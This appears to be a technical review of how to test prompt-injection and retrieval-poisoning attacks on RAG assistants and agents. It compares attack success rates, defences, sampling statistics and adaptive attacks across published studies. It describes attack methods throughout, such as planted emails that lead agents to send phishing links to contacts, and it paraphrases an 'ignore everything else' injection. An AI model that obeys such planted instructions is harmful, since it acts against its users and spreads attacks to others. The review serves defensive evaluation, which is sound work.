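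In Rag 'n Roll, even an unmodified malicious document was often retrieved, but this result doesn't carry over to indirect prompt injection. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted text that told the model to ignore everything else and answer "Yes". Across 11 public document collections, the retriever never placed this text among the top five passages. The results differ because a false document about a topic resembles questions on that topic, while a bare command usually does not. So if an unmodified injection is never retrieved, a tester still knows little about whether false documents would be.

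Chang, Bao and colleagues then used an automated search to find a few words that made the injected text more similar to the target question. When they planted one text per question, it was almost always retrieved in most collections and generally more than 80% of the time in the hardest. Success depended on how closely the fifth-best genuine passage matched the question, since the planted text had to beat that passage to be retrieved. In MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, this similarity averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. The size of the collection made no visible difference.

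The attack depended on some knowledge of the target's embedding model. Text prepared for a small Qwen model was retrieved only 10% of the time with OpenAI's embeddings, though text prepared for OpenAI's model transferred better to other models. Chang, Bao and colleagues did not test re-rankers or retrievers that combine embeddings with word matching, so they showed near-certain retrieval only for the simplest kind of pipeline.

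They also ran end-to-end tests with an agent that could search a mailbox, send email and run code. The mailbox came from the Enron corpus, a public archive of company email. Each of ten questions had one planted email, and the researchers repeated the tests five times. With GPT-4o, the planted email was always among the top five results, but the outcome depended on what it asked the agent to do:

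| Attacker's goal | Planted email retrieved | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 100% | 2% |
| Run malicious code | 100% | 4% |
| Send an email with a phishing link | 100% | 66% |
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | 100% | 92% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates can't be used to predict how current models will perform. But the rates ranged from 2% to 92% at the same level of retrieval, which is strong evidence that a retrieval score can't replace measuring ASR.

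Tests that skip retrieval can understate or overstate an attack's success rate. Chang, Bao and colleagues compared their results with a version of the test in which the injected text was certain to reach the model. With GPT-4o-mini, the malicious code ran in 4% of these cases, compared with 26% when the agent had to retrieve the email. An email that told the agent to pass on copies of the injected instructions succeeded more often when the text was certain to arrive (83%) than when the agent had to retrieve it (46%). The retrieved emails also contained the extra words that improved their ranking, so retrieval was not the only difference between the tests. Those words may have made the emails look more relevant to the user's task.

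### Competition from correct documents

Rag 'n Roll normally used one correct document and one malicious document for each question. In a smaller test with 20 questions, De Stefano and colleagues varied both numbers. Two unmodified malicious documents did about as well as one optimised for ranking, and six raised the success rate to about 60%. Four correct documents lowered it to about 45%. They suggested that duplicating correct information might be a better defence than adjusting the settings.

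Later work supports this. RAG Security Bench, a framework by Zhang and colleagues, covers 13 attacks, 7 defences and 5 question-answering datasets. Each dataset also has two expanded versions, one with 5 extra correct texts per target question and the other with 30. The default assistant retrieves five passages and answers with GPT-4o-mini, which also judges the answers. The table gives results on NQ for PoisonedRAG and for CorruptRAG-AK, an attack designed to make each planted text effective by itself.

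| Correct texts added per question | PoisonedRAG: retrieval score | PoisonedRAG: ASR | CorruptRAG-AK: retrieval score | CorruptRAG-AK: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 62% | 0.95 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.48 | 11% | 0.40 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.19 | 3% | 0.17 | 20% |

Both attacks became much weaker as correct texts displaced the planted ones. However, with five correct texts added, CorruptRAG-AK had a lower retrieval score than the other attack but more than four times its ASR. The number of planted passages that reach the model evidently matters less than how much each one influences the model's answer.

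The protection is probably smaller in practice. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the extra texts and put the target question at the start of each, which makes them rank unusually high. A company is unlikely to have 30 documents that begin with an employee's exact question.

These results also help explain why attacks in 2024 seldom exceeded 50%. In RAG Security Bench, PoisonedRAG had a retrieval score of 1.00 on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need information from several documents. With five passages, that score means essentially everything the model read was planted, and the ASR was 81%. In most of the Rag 'n Roll tests, by contrast, a single malicious document had to compete with a correct one. Chang, Bao and colleagues also planted single documents with false information, and reached 58% on NQ with Llama 2 7B. The limit that De Stefano and colleagues observed therefore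 seems to apply to one false document competing with a correct one, rather than to corpus poisoning in general.

### Defences that remove the evidence

A filter's false alarms can remove the passages with the correct answer. The most effective defence in RAG Security Bench, TrustRAG, groups similar passages, discards suspicious groups and asks the model to answer from the remaining passages and its own knowledge. On NQ, it reduced the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 62% to 5% and raised accuracy under attack from 27% to 68%. Without an attack, the undefended assistant answered 82% of these questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues found in the logs that TrustRAG often discarded every retrieved passage, even when all of them were harmless.

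A model can answer many NQ questions without any passages because the answers are on Wikipedia, but it has not memorized a company's hotel limit. The same filter would probably make the staff assistant lose far more correct answers than the NQ results suggest, so the tester would have to measure utility on the company's own documents.

The overall ASR can also hide harm that a defence causes. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) asked the same questions with clean and poisoned collections, each with and without the defence. On HotpotQA and NQ, they found that defences stopped some attacks but also introduced the attacker's answer in cases where it had not appeared before. If a defence prevents 20 successful attacks and introduces 5 new ones, the ASR shows only a net reduction of 15. Testers can see the new failures only if they compare the responses to each question with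 and without the defence.

Zhang and colleagues took attack texts prepared for a simple pipeline and tested them on six RAG designs that were more complex. The texts still worked on many of them. FLARE was much more resistant because it searches only when the model is unsure of its first answer, so its protection depends on how much the model already knows. Attacks also became weaker in conversations, where the assistant uses the earlier turns to rewrite each question before it searches.

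### How much the settings matter

Settings and models can make a large difference, so the conclusion that they make little difference was too broad. In RAG Security Bench, the Phantom attack had an ASR of zero on NQ when the retriever used cosine similarity. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the inner product, which also depends on the vectors' lengths, the ASR rose to 97%. Testing only with cosine similarity would have made the attack seem ineffective. In one of their comparisons, all ten language models were vulnerable, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was markedly more resistant than the others.

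*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects together by testing all 432 combinations of its chosen settings on 100 matched pairs of questions. Using the model gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout raised ASR by about 17 percentage points, the largest effect of any single factor. Compared with BM25, an embedding retriever lowered ASR by about 7 points, and a retriever that follows links between documents lowered it by about 14. Chunk size hardly mattered, but the paper tested only 512 and 768 tokens.

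The number of retrieved passages has no consistent effect. De Stefano and colleagues found that retrieving more helped the assistant. Pereira and colleagues found that going from two to five raised the chance of retrieving a planted passage by about 9 percentage points, while the effect on ASR depended on the dataset and the retriever. In RAG Security Bench, more passages made little difference to most attacks on the original NQ, where the extra passages were mostly irrelevant. An additional passage helps if it contains the correct answer and harms if it is also planted, so the right value of *k* depends on the document collection.

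Splitting and re-ranking can have a much larger effect than they did in 2024. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) first tested PoisonedRAG on a pipeline with only a retriever and a model. With GPT-4o and questions from NQ, its ASR was 88.2%, which fell to 13.3% after they added chunking and a re-ranker. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed, from 46.2% to 45.1%, so the drop did not come from a broken pipeline. They added both steps at once and used chunks of at most 512 characters, so the result doesn't contradict De Stefano and colleagues' finding that most re-rankers alone did little. In the test with the 88.2% ASR, 32.6% of responses contained the correct answer, so the ASR must include many ambiguous answers if both measures cover the same questions. The comparable figure from Rag 'n Roll is therefore the one that counts ambiguous answers as successes.

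Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, found the same weakness in earlier attacks, whose inventors had mostly tested them on documents too short to be split. Slightly rewording the user's question could also halve an attack's effectiveness. They warn that companies that use these attacks to test their own systems may think those systems are safer than they are.

In the second part of their experiment, Nie and colleagues tested an attack that they designed with splitting and re-ranking in mind. Its ASR was 92.8% on the simple pipeline and 92.2% on the full one. The attack assumes that the attacker has open models of the same type as those in the target, which many attackers will not have. But a company that tested its assistant only with the original PoisonedRAG texts would record an ASR of about 13% and might overestimate how well its re-ranker protects against an attacker who does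 have them.

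## How much of the configuration space a test covers

Nie and colleagues found that a pipeline can stop one attack and fail against another, so a result for one combination of parts may poorly predict the result for another. The configuration space is the set of all combinations a tester could assemble. Its size is the product of the number of options for each part, and testers rarely run more than a small fraction of it.

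Testers commonly choose which configurations to test in one of three ways. A full grid covers every combination of the listed values. A one-at-a-time design starts from a default configuration and changes a single value in each test. For a screened subset, the tester runs a small first round to find the combinations that matter most, then uses the remaining runs on those.

### Counting the combinations in Rag 'n Roll

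De Stefano and colleagues listed four to six values for each parameter of their pipeline, including the default. The number of possible combinations is:

5 (chunk size) × 5 (overlap) × 5 (retriever) × 5 (*k*) × 4 (re-ranker) × 5 (language model) × 4 (use of the passages) × 6 (temperature) × 4 (top-p) = 1,200,000

The retriever counts once here because the question and the chunks normally need the same embedding model. Changing one value at a time requires only the default configuration and one more for each alternative value:

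1 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 5 + 3 = 35

With 119 questions, the full grid needs 142.8 million answers for each attack, and the one-at-a-time design needs 4,165. At one second per answer, the full grid would take about four and a half years and the one-at-a-time design about 70 minutes.

The paper states that Rag 'n Roll "exhaustively evaluates the configuration space", but its experiments varied one parameter at a time and covered only about 35 of the 1.2 million combinations in its parameter table (0.003%). The count of 35 is approximate because the paper's counts of its chunk-size and overlap tests are inconsistent. The "optimal" configuration used a chunk size of 1,200 and a top-p of 0. Neither value is in the table, so this configuration isn't among the 1.2 million.

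### Interactions between components

A one-at-a-time design shows what each change does when everything else stays at its default. It can't detect interactions, where the effect of one component depends on another.

Suppose the staff assistant has two optional defences, an injection filter and a marker. The marker puts a special character between the words of every retrieved passage, so that the model can recognise the passage as data. The ASRs in this example are invented:

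| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 40% | 20% |
| Filter | 25% | 38% |

Each defence helps when used alone. If each stopped its usual share of the attacks that the other let through, the two together would give an ASR of 12.5%. But they almost cancel out, because the special characters hide injections from the filter, which then strips the characters before the model sees them. The marker lowers ASR by 20 points without the filter and raises it by 13 points with the filter, so the interaction, which is the difference between these effects, is 33 points. Testing one defence at a time would miss only the combination of both, which is the configuration a cautious company would probably deploy.

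Real tests show the same pattern. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, attacked DeepSeek Harness, which is an agent program despite its name. They varied the carrier, meaning the kind of content that holds the injection, and delivered each carrier either as plain text or as a real file whose contents the software had to extract. These are the success rates for two of the carriers, with 455 runs in each cell:

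| Carrier | Text | File |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Hidden Unicode characters | 0.0% | 25.5% |

The combination of files and hidden characters had the highest rate of any carrier in the study. A tester who started with web pages as text and changed one thing at a time would miss this and conclude that files are slightly safer and hidden characters are harmless. Averaging over all carriers also hides the result, since the averages were 5.1% for text and 6.2% for files.

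Interactions can also be ordinary software faults. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four defences for an agent's memory, first separately and then together. The combined version wrapped the defences around one another, which cut the re-ranking defence off from the memory store, and it failed on every question. Bhowmik noticed the fault because the program crashed, and fixed it before the reported runs, but without a crash the failure could have been mistaken for a valid result.

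### Covering pairs instead of the whole grid

A full grid reveals any interaction among the values it includes. Pereira and colleagues could run one because they limited themselves to 432 combinations. Some combinations may also be impossible, which makes the grid smaller. For example, *RAG-TESTER* (2026), a tool for finding failures in retrieval pipelines, paired eight language models with six embedding models, but only 24 of the 48 pairings were compatible.

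Software testers often use a compromise called pairwise testing, in which every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. The US standards institute NIST studied software failures between 1999 and 2004 and found that one or two parameters caused most of them. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that testers can find nearly all faults by covering combinations of four to six parameters, without running every configuration.

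The Rag 'n Roll parameters contain 820 pairs of values. The 35 one-at-a-time configurations cover 308 of these and omit the 512 in which both values differ from the default. A pairwise design could cover every pair with about as many configurations. It needs at least 30, because each of the six temperatures must be combined with each of the five chunk sizes, and in practice it would need somewhat more.

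The comparison with software faults is limited, though, because a bug either appears or doesn't, while ASR is a rate that many parameters can shift slightly. If a pairwise test gives a high ASR, the tester needs more runs to find which pair caused it.

### pikit's grid and its defence test

In September 2026, Tencent's Zhuque Lab, which had also run the DeepSeek tests, published *pikit* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for building such grids. It separates the wording of an indirect prompt injection from its carrier and the defence it meets. Each of the three has a registry, where the software looks up components by name. The toolkit comes with 13 attacks, 16 text or file carriers, 9 preventive defences, and 3 detectors that examine content without changing the prompt.

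To add a component, a developer writes a short class and gives it a name. An attack combines the attacker's goal with a prompt and returns a new string, a carrier embeds that string in a document, and a defence rewrites the prompt. Because the attack doesn't depend on the carrier, any attack can be combined with any carrier. The tester lists the values to test in a configuration file, and a program called MatrixRunner runs every combination, scores it and saves the full record. Adding a seventeenth carrier would create 234 new combinations of attack, delivery mode and defence without any code beyond the carrier's class.

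The scoring rule separates full success from partial effects, such as an agent that discusses the injected instruction or calls the right tool with the wrong arguments. Only full successes count towards ASR, and runs that crash or time out are excluded.

Ying and colleagues tested nine defences on pi, an open-source coding agent, with a model they don't name. The 13 attacks, 16 carriers and two delivery modes form 416 combinations. Testing every combination with all 35 attacker goals and all nine defences would have taken 131,040 runs. The researchers tested the defences on only the nine combinations that had looked most dangerous in an earlier screening. This reduced the total to 2,835 runs, of which 2,832 finished.

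The attack success rate, pooled over all nine defences, fell from 6.00% to 1.69%, a relative reduction of 71.8%. The experiment tested each defence alone, so it provides no evidence about the 36 possible pairs of defences. The published results don't include utility.

A detector that flags any content longer than 2,000 characters caught 35 of 315 contaminated documents. Each of the nine combinations has 35 goals, so the detector may have caught every document from one combination and none from the other eight. A different selection of combinations could have given it a much higher or lower score.

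### What 19 successes can support

The percentages come from small counts. Multiplying them by the number of runs gives the successes in the table below. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found reliable for small samples, unlike the usual method based on the normal distribution.

| Defence | Successes / runs | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
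| None | 19 / 315 | 6.0% | 3.9–9.2% |
| Few-shot warning | 1 / 315 | 0.3% | 0.1–1.8% |
| Instruction hierarchy | 1 / 315 | 0.3% | 0.1–1.8% |
| Spotlighting | 3 / 314 | 1.0% | 0.3–2.8% |
| Self-reminder | 4 / 314 | 1.3% | 0.5–3.2% |
| Instructional | 6 / 315 | 1.9% | 0.9–4.1% |
| Delimiters | 6 / 315 | 1.9% | 0.9–4.1% |
| Retokenization | 7 / 315 | 2.2% | 1.1–4.5% |
| Sandwich | 10 / 315 | 3.2% | 1.7–5.7% |
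| Random-sequence enclosure | 10 / 314 | 3.2% | 1.7–5.8% |

The pooled result is based on 19 distinct undefended successes. It counts each success once per defence, with one missing where a run failed, which gives a total of 170. With the defences applied, the total falls to 48.

All the defences were tested on the same cases, so they should be compared case by case, but the published totals don't show which cases changed. We can still use the totals to calculate the range of possible *p*-values. For the seven defences with seven or fewer successful attacks, the improvement over no defence is statistically significant whichever cases changed. For sandwich and random-sequence enclosure, the *p*-value could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.14.

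The ranking of the defences is much less certain. The difference between one success and ten is probably real, although choosing the two extremes from 36 possible comparisons weakens the evidence. The difference between one and six could easily be chance. Ying and colleagues conclude that defences that state which instructions take priority consistently outperform those that only enclose the untrusted text. The data support this for the top and bottom of the table, but they don't show that the top two defences outperform delimiters, which enclose the text.

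Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they treat the 315 cases as independent when the same 35 goals recur in all nine combinations. In the DeepSeek tests, three of the 35 goals only required the agent to print a certain text, while the rest required a harmful action. By the LLM judge's count, Ying and colleagues found success rates of 35.7% for the three printing goals and 2.5% for the rest, so those three goals produced more than half of all the successes. The 19 successes in the pikit test may likewise come from only a few goals.

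### Choosing the cases with the highest scores

Screening also causes a problem if the runs that identify the riskiest combinations are reused as the undefended baseline. Some combinations score high partly through luck that won't repeat in the defended runs, so their scores would tend to fall even if the defense had no effect.

In the extreme case, all 416 combinations have the same true ASR of 2%. If a tester ran each one on 35 goals, about two combinations would have four or more successes by chance, and about eleven others would have exactly three. The top nine would then have roughly 29 successes in 315 runs, or 9%. If the tester reran those nine with a defence that does nothing, about six attacks would succeed, and the defence would seem to have cut ASR by almost 80%.

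Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Confidence intervals don't correct it, because they describe the noise in a comparison fixed in advance. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) treats how much a chosen position benefits from noise as a separate question. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) proves that when picking the best of several candidate changes, the exaggeration shrinks as real differences account for more of the spread in scores. Combinations of attack and carrier differ greatly, as seen with the hidden characters, so the effect in practice should be smaller than in the extreme case.

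It is unclear whether this bias affected pikit's result. The paper describes the nine combinations as the top ones from "baseline screening" and links every defended run to an exact baseline run by an identifier. This wording suggests that the screening runs were the baseline, but the paper doesn't say so. It also cites the DeepSeek tests as the reason for concentrating on a few combinations. If the combinations were chosen from those tests and the baseline came from new runs on pi, the bias would disappear. An ASR of 6.0% is surprisingly low for a high-risk subset, given that the average over the whole DeepSeek grid was 5.6%, but a more resistant agent or model could explain that under either reading.

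If the two weakest defences had no effect, their 3.2% would be a better estimate of the undefended rate, and the pooled reduction would be about 47% instead of 72%. Comparisons among the defences would not change, since they all faced the same selected cases.

The remedy is to rerun the chosen combinations without a defence and use only the new runs as the baseline. NIST's *Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter on designing experiments, recommends standard control runs at both the start and the end, which would also show whether a hosted model had changed between them. Even with fresh runs, screening without a defence misses any attack that works only when a certain defence is present.

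### Dividing a fixed budget

The cost of a test is roughly the number of combinations times the number of goals, repetitions and rounds of attack. A round is one attempt by an attacker who can revise the text after seeing the result. The DeepSeek grid used 14,560 runs, and a tester could spend about the same number in very different ways:

| Priority | Combinations | Goals | Repetitions | Rounds | Total |
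|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 416 | 35 | 1 | 1 | 14,560 |
| Repetition | 41 | 35 | 10 | 1 | 14,350 |
| Attack strength | 8 | 35 | 1 | 52 | 14,560 |

Testing many combinations finds surprising ones but measures each poorly. If all 35 runs of a combination fail, its true attack success rate could still be almost 10%.

Repetition helps only when results vary between runs. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) reports identical counts across ten repetitions in each of four scenarios, because its simulated targets always respond in the same way. A real model's answers do vary, but repeating a question doesn't add a new one to the sample. Bhowmik ran each condition three times and took the majority result for each question, which only reduced the noise. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an ASR of 1% from one of 3%, a tester comparing separate samples needs about 760 independent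 cases for each defence, more than twice what pikit used.

Testing with weak attacks can make every defence look good. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests with fewer than 50 to 100 rounds risk greatly overestimating a defence. Its attacker did the most damage to Gemini and GPT-5.4 within 10 rounds, but needed 300 against Claude. A test that tried each configuration only once would have missed most of this damage.

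NIST's handbook chapter recommends a sequence of smaller experiments rather than one big one. For the staff assistant, the company could start by running quick, fixed attacks on a pairwise set of configurations, then retest the few worst configurations on new questions with a fresh baseline. It could save the long attacks for the configuration it intends to deploy.

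## Testing defences with attacks that adapt to them

Before the company deploys its chosen configuration, it needs to know whether the defences will hold against someone who is trying to get around them. Developers often support a new defence with a low ASR on a fixed set of attacks. The argument that this isn't enough has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A claim that a defence works concerns attackers who know the defence, or can at least see which attempts fail, and who change their attacks in response.
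2. The people who wrote a static attack set did so without that knowledge.
3. A low ASR on static attacks therefore doesn't support the claim.

The first premise, that the attacker knows how the system works, comes from computer security. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. Keeping the choice of defence secret may not help much. Many defences are free to download, so an attacker can rehearse against the likely ones, and some attacks succeed without any knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares the tool calls. With Llama 3.3 70B, an automated search succeeded in 76% of cases when given no information about MELON and in 95% when given full information.

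The second premise is true by definition, and in practice the problem can be worse, because some developers train their defences on the same kinds of attack they later test them on. The conclusion is a little too strong, because a low static ASR does support the narrower claim that the defence stops the attacks in the test and probably close copies of them. How much more it supports depends on how far the ASR rises when attackers adapt.

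### What static tests are good for

Static tests take few resources and use the same attacks every time. When the company changes its model or retriever, it can rerun several hundred stored attacks overnight. A rise in ASR from 2% to 10% would suggest that the change had weakened something. Adaptive tests are less suitable for catching such regressions because the attacks would have changed too.

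A high static ASR is also informative, since a defence that fails against untailored attacks is unlikely to withstand tailored ones. Geng and colleagues inserted undisguised malicious requests into passages and asked ten models questions about those passages. The requests succeeded in 70% of cases against GPT-5 and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant of the ten.

The results of replaying stored attacks depend heavily on where the attacks come from. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) replayed attacks that people had written during a public contest. The attack success rate was 32% for Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, compared with below 5% on earlier benchmarks such as AgentDojo. For GPT-5 it was 22.8%, compared with at most 0.2% on earlier agent benchmarks. These replays were still static tests, because nobody had rewritten the attacks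 for the new models.

### What an adaptive test needs

Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as a loop. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended application, keeps the most promising ones and uses them to write the next batch. The attacker may be a person, a search program that asks an LLM for rewrites, or a model that learns from rewards for successful texts. To support this, a framework has to expose:

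- **Feedback from the defence.** The least informative kind is whether the attack succeeded. A framework can also return the application's output, the detector's verdict or its confidence score. Geng and colleagues' attack makes the text less conspicuous if the defence caught it, and more insistent if the model ignored it.
- **A query budget.** Nasr and colleagues allowed their search up to 800 queries per case. *AutoDojo* allows six rewrites for each combination of attacker's goal and place to inject, and tries each rewrite on every user task that reads the injected content.
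- **A stopping rule.** Geng and colleagues' attack stops at the first success, which may be a lucky one. AutoDojo uses its whole budget and returns the new text that worked on the most user tasks.

The score that guides the attacker should also be separate from the judge that decides the final result. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. For this reason, they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

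Results from adaptive attacks are harder to repeat. The attacker is usually an LLM that writes different attacks on each run, and Nasr and colleagues found high variance between runs of their search. Each defence also faces different attacks, so a tester can't compare two defences attack by attack. Testers can publish the attacks for others to replay, but replayed attacks don't adapt to the defence being tested.

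*AutoDojo* reports results from single runs because repeating them all would be too expensive, but it does test how much the choice of attacking model matters. Against the detector PIGuard, three different models achieved attack success rates of 28.0%, 26.2% and 24.9%.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, on 12 published defences that included prompting methods, specially trained models and detectors. Most of the original papers had reported an ASR near zero, but the adaptive attacks achieved an ASR above 90% against most of the defences. The researchers tested the defences that suited AgentDojo on 80 of its cases, using several models. The table shows the ASR of AgentDojo's standard fixed attack and then of the adaptive search.

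| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so only the adaptive search could show whether the defences helped. Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defences give no more robustness than the undefended model, but spotlighting lowered GPT-5 Mini's ASR from 75% to 47%. Sampling noise in 80 cases is unlikely to explain a gap that large, though a second run of the search might have narrowed it. PIGuard resisted attacks best with Gemini, but it reduced the agent's utility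 from 74% to 39%.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank the 12 defences, because they tested the defences on different benchmarks. They also left out defences that plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. Most of the selected attacks could not have succeeded against that kind of defence.

### Results by task in PIArena

Geng and colleagues kept the attacks and defences the same and varied the task. Their fixed attack combines several well-known tricks, and their adaptive attack starts from ten rewriting strategies. Both the attacker and the default target were Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. This table again gives the fixed ASR and then the adaptive ASR, for three of the 13 datasets and on average across all 13.

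| Defence | Average utility, no attack | Short passages (SQuAD v2) | Retrieved passages (NQ) | Long reports (GovReport) | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 97% → 100% | 68% → 100% | 89% → 100% | 72% → 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 1% → 85% | 5% → 92% | 3% → 100% | 4% → 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 1% → 9% | 5% → 8% | 6% → 42% | 7% → 21% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 24% → 93% | 33% → 82% | 11% → 11% | 22% → 58% |
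| PromptArmor | 74% | 60% → 100% | 62% → 98% | 89% → 100% | 58% → 92% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 15% → 78% | 23% → 37% | 3% → 44% | 12% → 45% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 0% → 100% | 21% → 99% | 83% → 100% | 25% → 92% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 1% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 87% | 72% → 100% | 22% → 79% |

PISanitizer, which deletes suspicious text, looked like the best choice under the fixed attack, with an attack success rate of 4% and no loss of utility. Under the adaptive attack, the success rate was 86%. PromptGuard stopped every fixed attack in short passages but few in long reports, so even a test using only fixed attacks would have exposed this weakness if it had included long documents.

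Adapting the attack did not make it more successful against DataFilter, an LLM that removes injections, on four of the six long-document datasets. On three of those four, DataFilter also damaged the legitimate task. For example, utility on a passage-finding task fell from 100% to 34% with no attack present. On the fourth, GovReport, DataFilter kept nearly all its utility, so it seems to have resisted the attack there, at least from this small attacking model. Attention Tracker's near-zero ASR means little, because it also blocked most harmless requests.

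Geng and colleagues' conclusion that SecAlign++ has only 45% utility under the adaptive attack looks doubtful. Their table gives it zero utility on all six long-document datasets, even where the attack succeeded only 2% of the time. Those zeros are probably missing values or an error, because the other three defences that aren't detectors also have zeros there, and the table gives no utility under attack for detectors. On the other seven datasets, SecAlign++'s utility under the adaptive attack averages 83%.

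Some attacks, like the false hotel page, don't need to adapt because they contain no instructions. When Geng and colleagues planted false information in passages from NQ, the attack success rate was 81% with no defence and with PIGuard. PISanitizer lowered it only to 67%.

### Where adaptation gained little

*AutoDojo* covers a type of defence that Nasr and colleagues left out and PIArena did not test, which restricts what the agent can do. Its attacker sees only how often each text succeeds, and doesn't know which defence is present. These are results for GPT-4o-mini on three of AgentDojo's suites:

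| Defence | Utility, no attack | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT (checks actions against a plan) | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent (limits tool calls by policy) | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE (checks where tool arguments came from) | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
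| CaMeL (plans first, then checks arguments) | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Adapting the attacks made a large difference against the filters, because an attacker can reword an injection until it resembles ordinary data. Rewording doesn't change where an account number came from, which is what ROPE and CaMeL check. CaMeL had a perfect score but lost much of its utility, while ROPE and Progent lost only a few points. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent's utility fell below 7%, while ROPE with GPT-4o-mini kept most of its utility and had an adaptive ASR of 2.9%. ROPE therefore has the best combined results. However, four of the six people who wrote *AutoDojo* also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

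The adaptive ASR is sometimes lower than the static one because AutoDojo must return a new text, even when one of the attacks it started from worked better. A real attacker would use whichever worked best, so the higher ASR is the better estimate of the risk.

When *AutoDojo*'s attacker also received the PIGuard detector's scores and the reason for each failure, its attack success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. It wrote texts that passed the detector but no longer worked on the agent.

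With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks also succeeded more often when the user let a document decide what the agent should do (13 of 24 cases) than when the user specified everything (22 of 127). The 24 cases come from only four user tasks, so the exact rate for that group is uncertain. An employee who tells the staff assistant to "deal with this invoice" is probably at more risk than one who states the amount and the account.

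### New templates or real adaptation

ASR may be higher in an adaptive test because the attacks are new to the defence, rather than because they adapt to it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* separates these explanations with a three-stage test on AgentDojo's Slack suite, in which an agent works with a messaging service. The first stage uses an existing AgentDojo attack. Cases that withstand this attack are then tested with seven new but fixed templates, which present the injection as trustworthy information. In the third stage, an LLM with knowledge of the defence attacks the remaining cases, revising its attack over ten rounds.

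| Defence | Existing attack | New templates | Adaptive attack | Total ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

Both defences use an LLM to clean tool results. The Sanitizer, the paper's own defence, had an ASR of zero on all of AgentDojo with the standard attack. Most of PromptArmor's increase in ASR came from the new templates, so a better static test would have revealed it. The Sanitizer's main weakness appeared only when the attacker adapted. In the last stage, the attacker broke 20% of the Sanitizer's remaining unbroken cases (17.5 of 87.5) and 12.5% of PromptArmor's (3.5 of 28). PromptArmor's remaining cases were probably harder, since the templates had already broken the easier ones. Even so, the Sanitizer's lower total ASR doesn't show that it resists adaptation better.

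### People as attackers

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI staff and testers from the UK's AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace. On workspace tasks they had held back, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%, which shows that the new wording did not suit only the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. The tests varied the attacks and environments but included no defence modules, so they measure how much a static test overrated the model's own resistance to attack.

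Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest varied more parts of the application. Contestants emailed a simulated assistant to try to make it send an unauthorised message. The first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, had 40 configurations: four retrieval scenarios, two models and five defence set-ups, one of which combined all the others. Contestants knew how the defences worked and learned which steps of each attempt had succeeded, but couldn't see the model's output.

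Abdelnabi and colleagues counted about 371,000 attempts in this phase, of which around 3,000 (0.8%) succeeded completely. Another 21,400 made the assistant send the right message but were caught by a detector. Attempts that escaped detection triggered the email tool 4% of the time, compared with 19% for flagged attempts. People therefore faced the same trade-off as AutoDojo's attacker, because wording that got past the detector was less likely to make the model comply.

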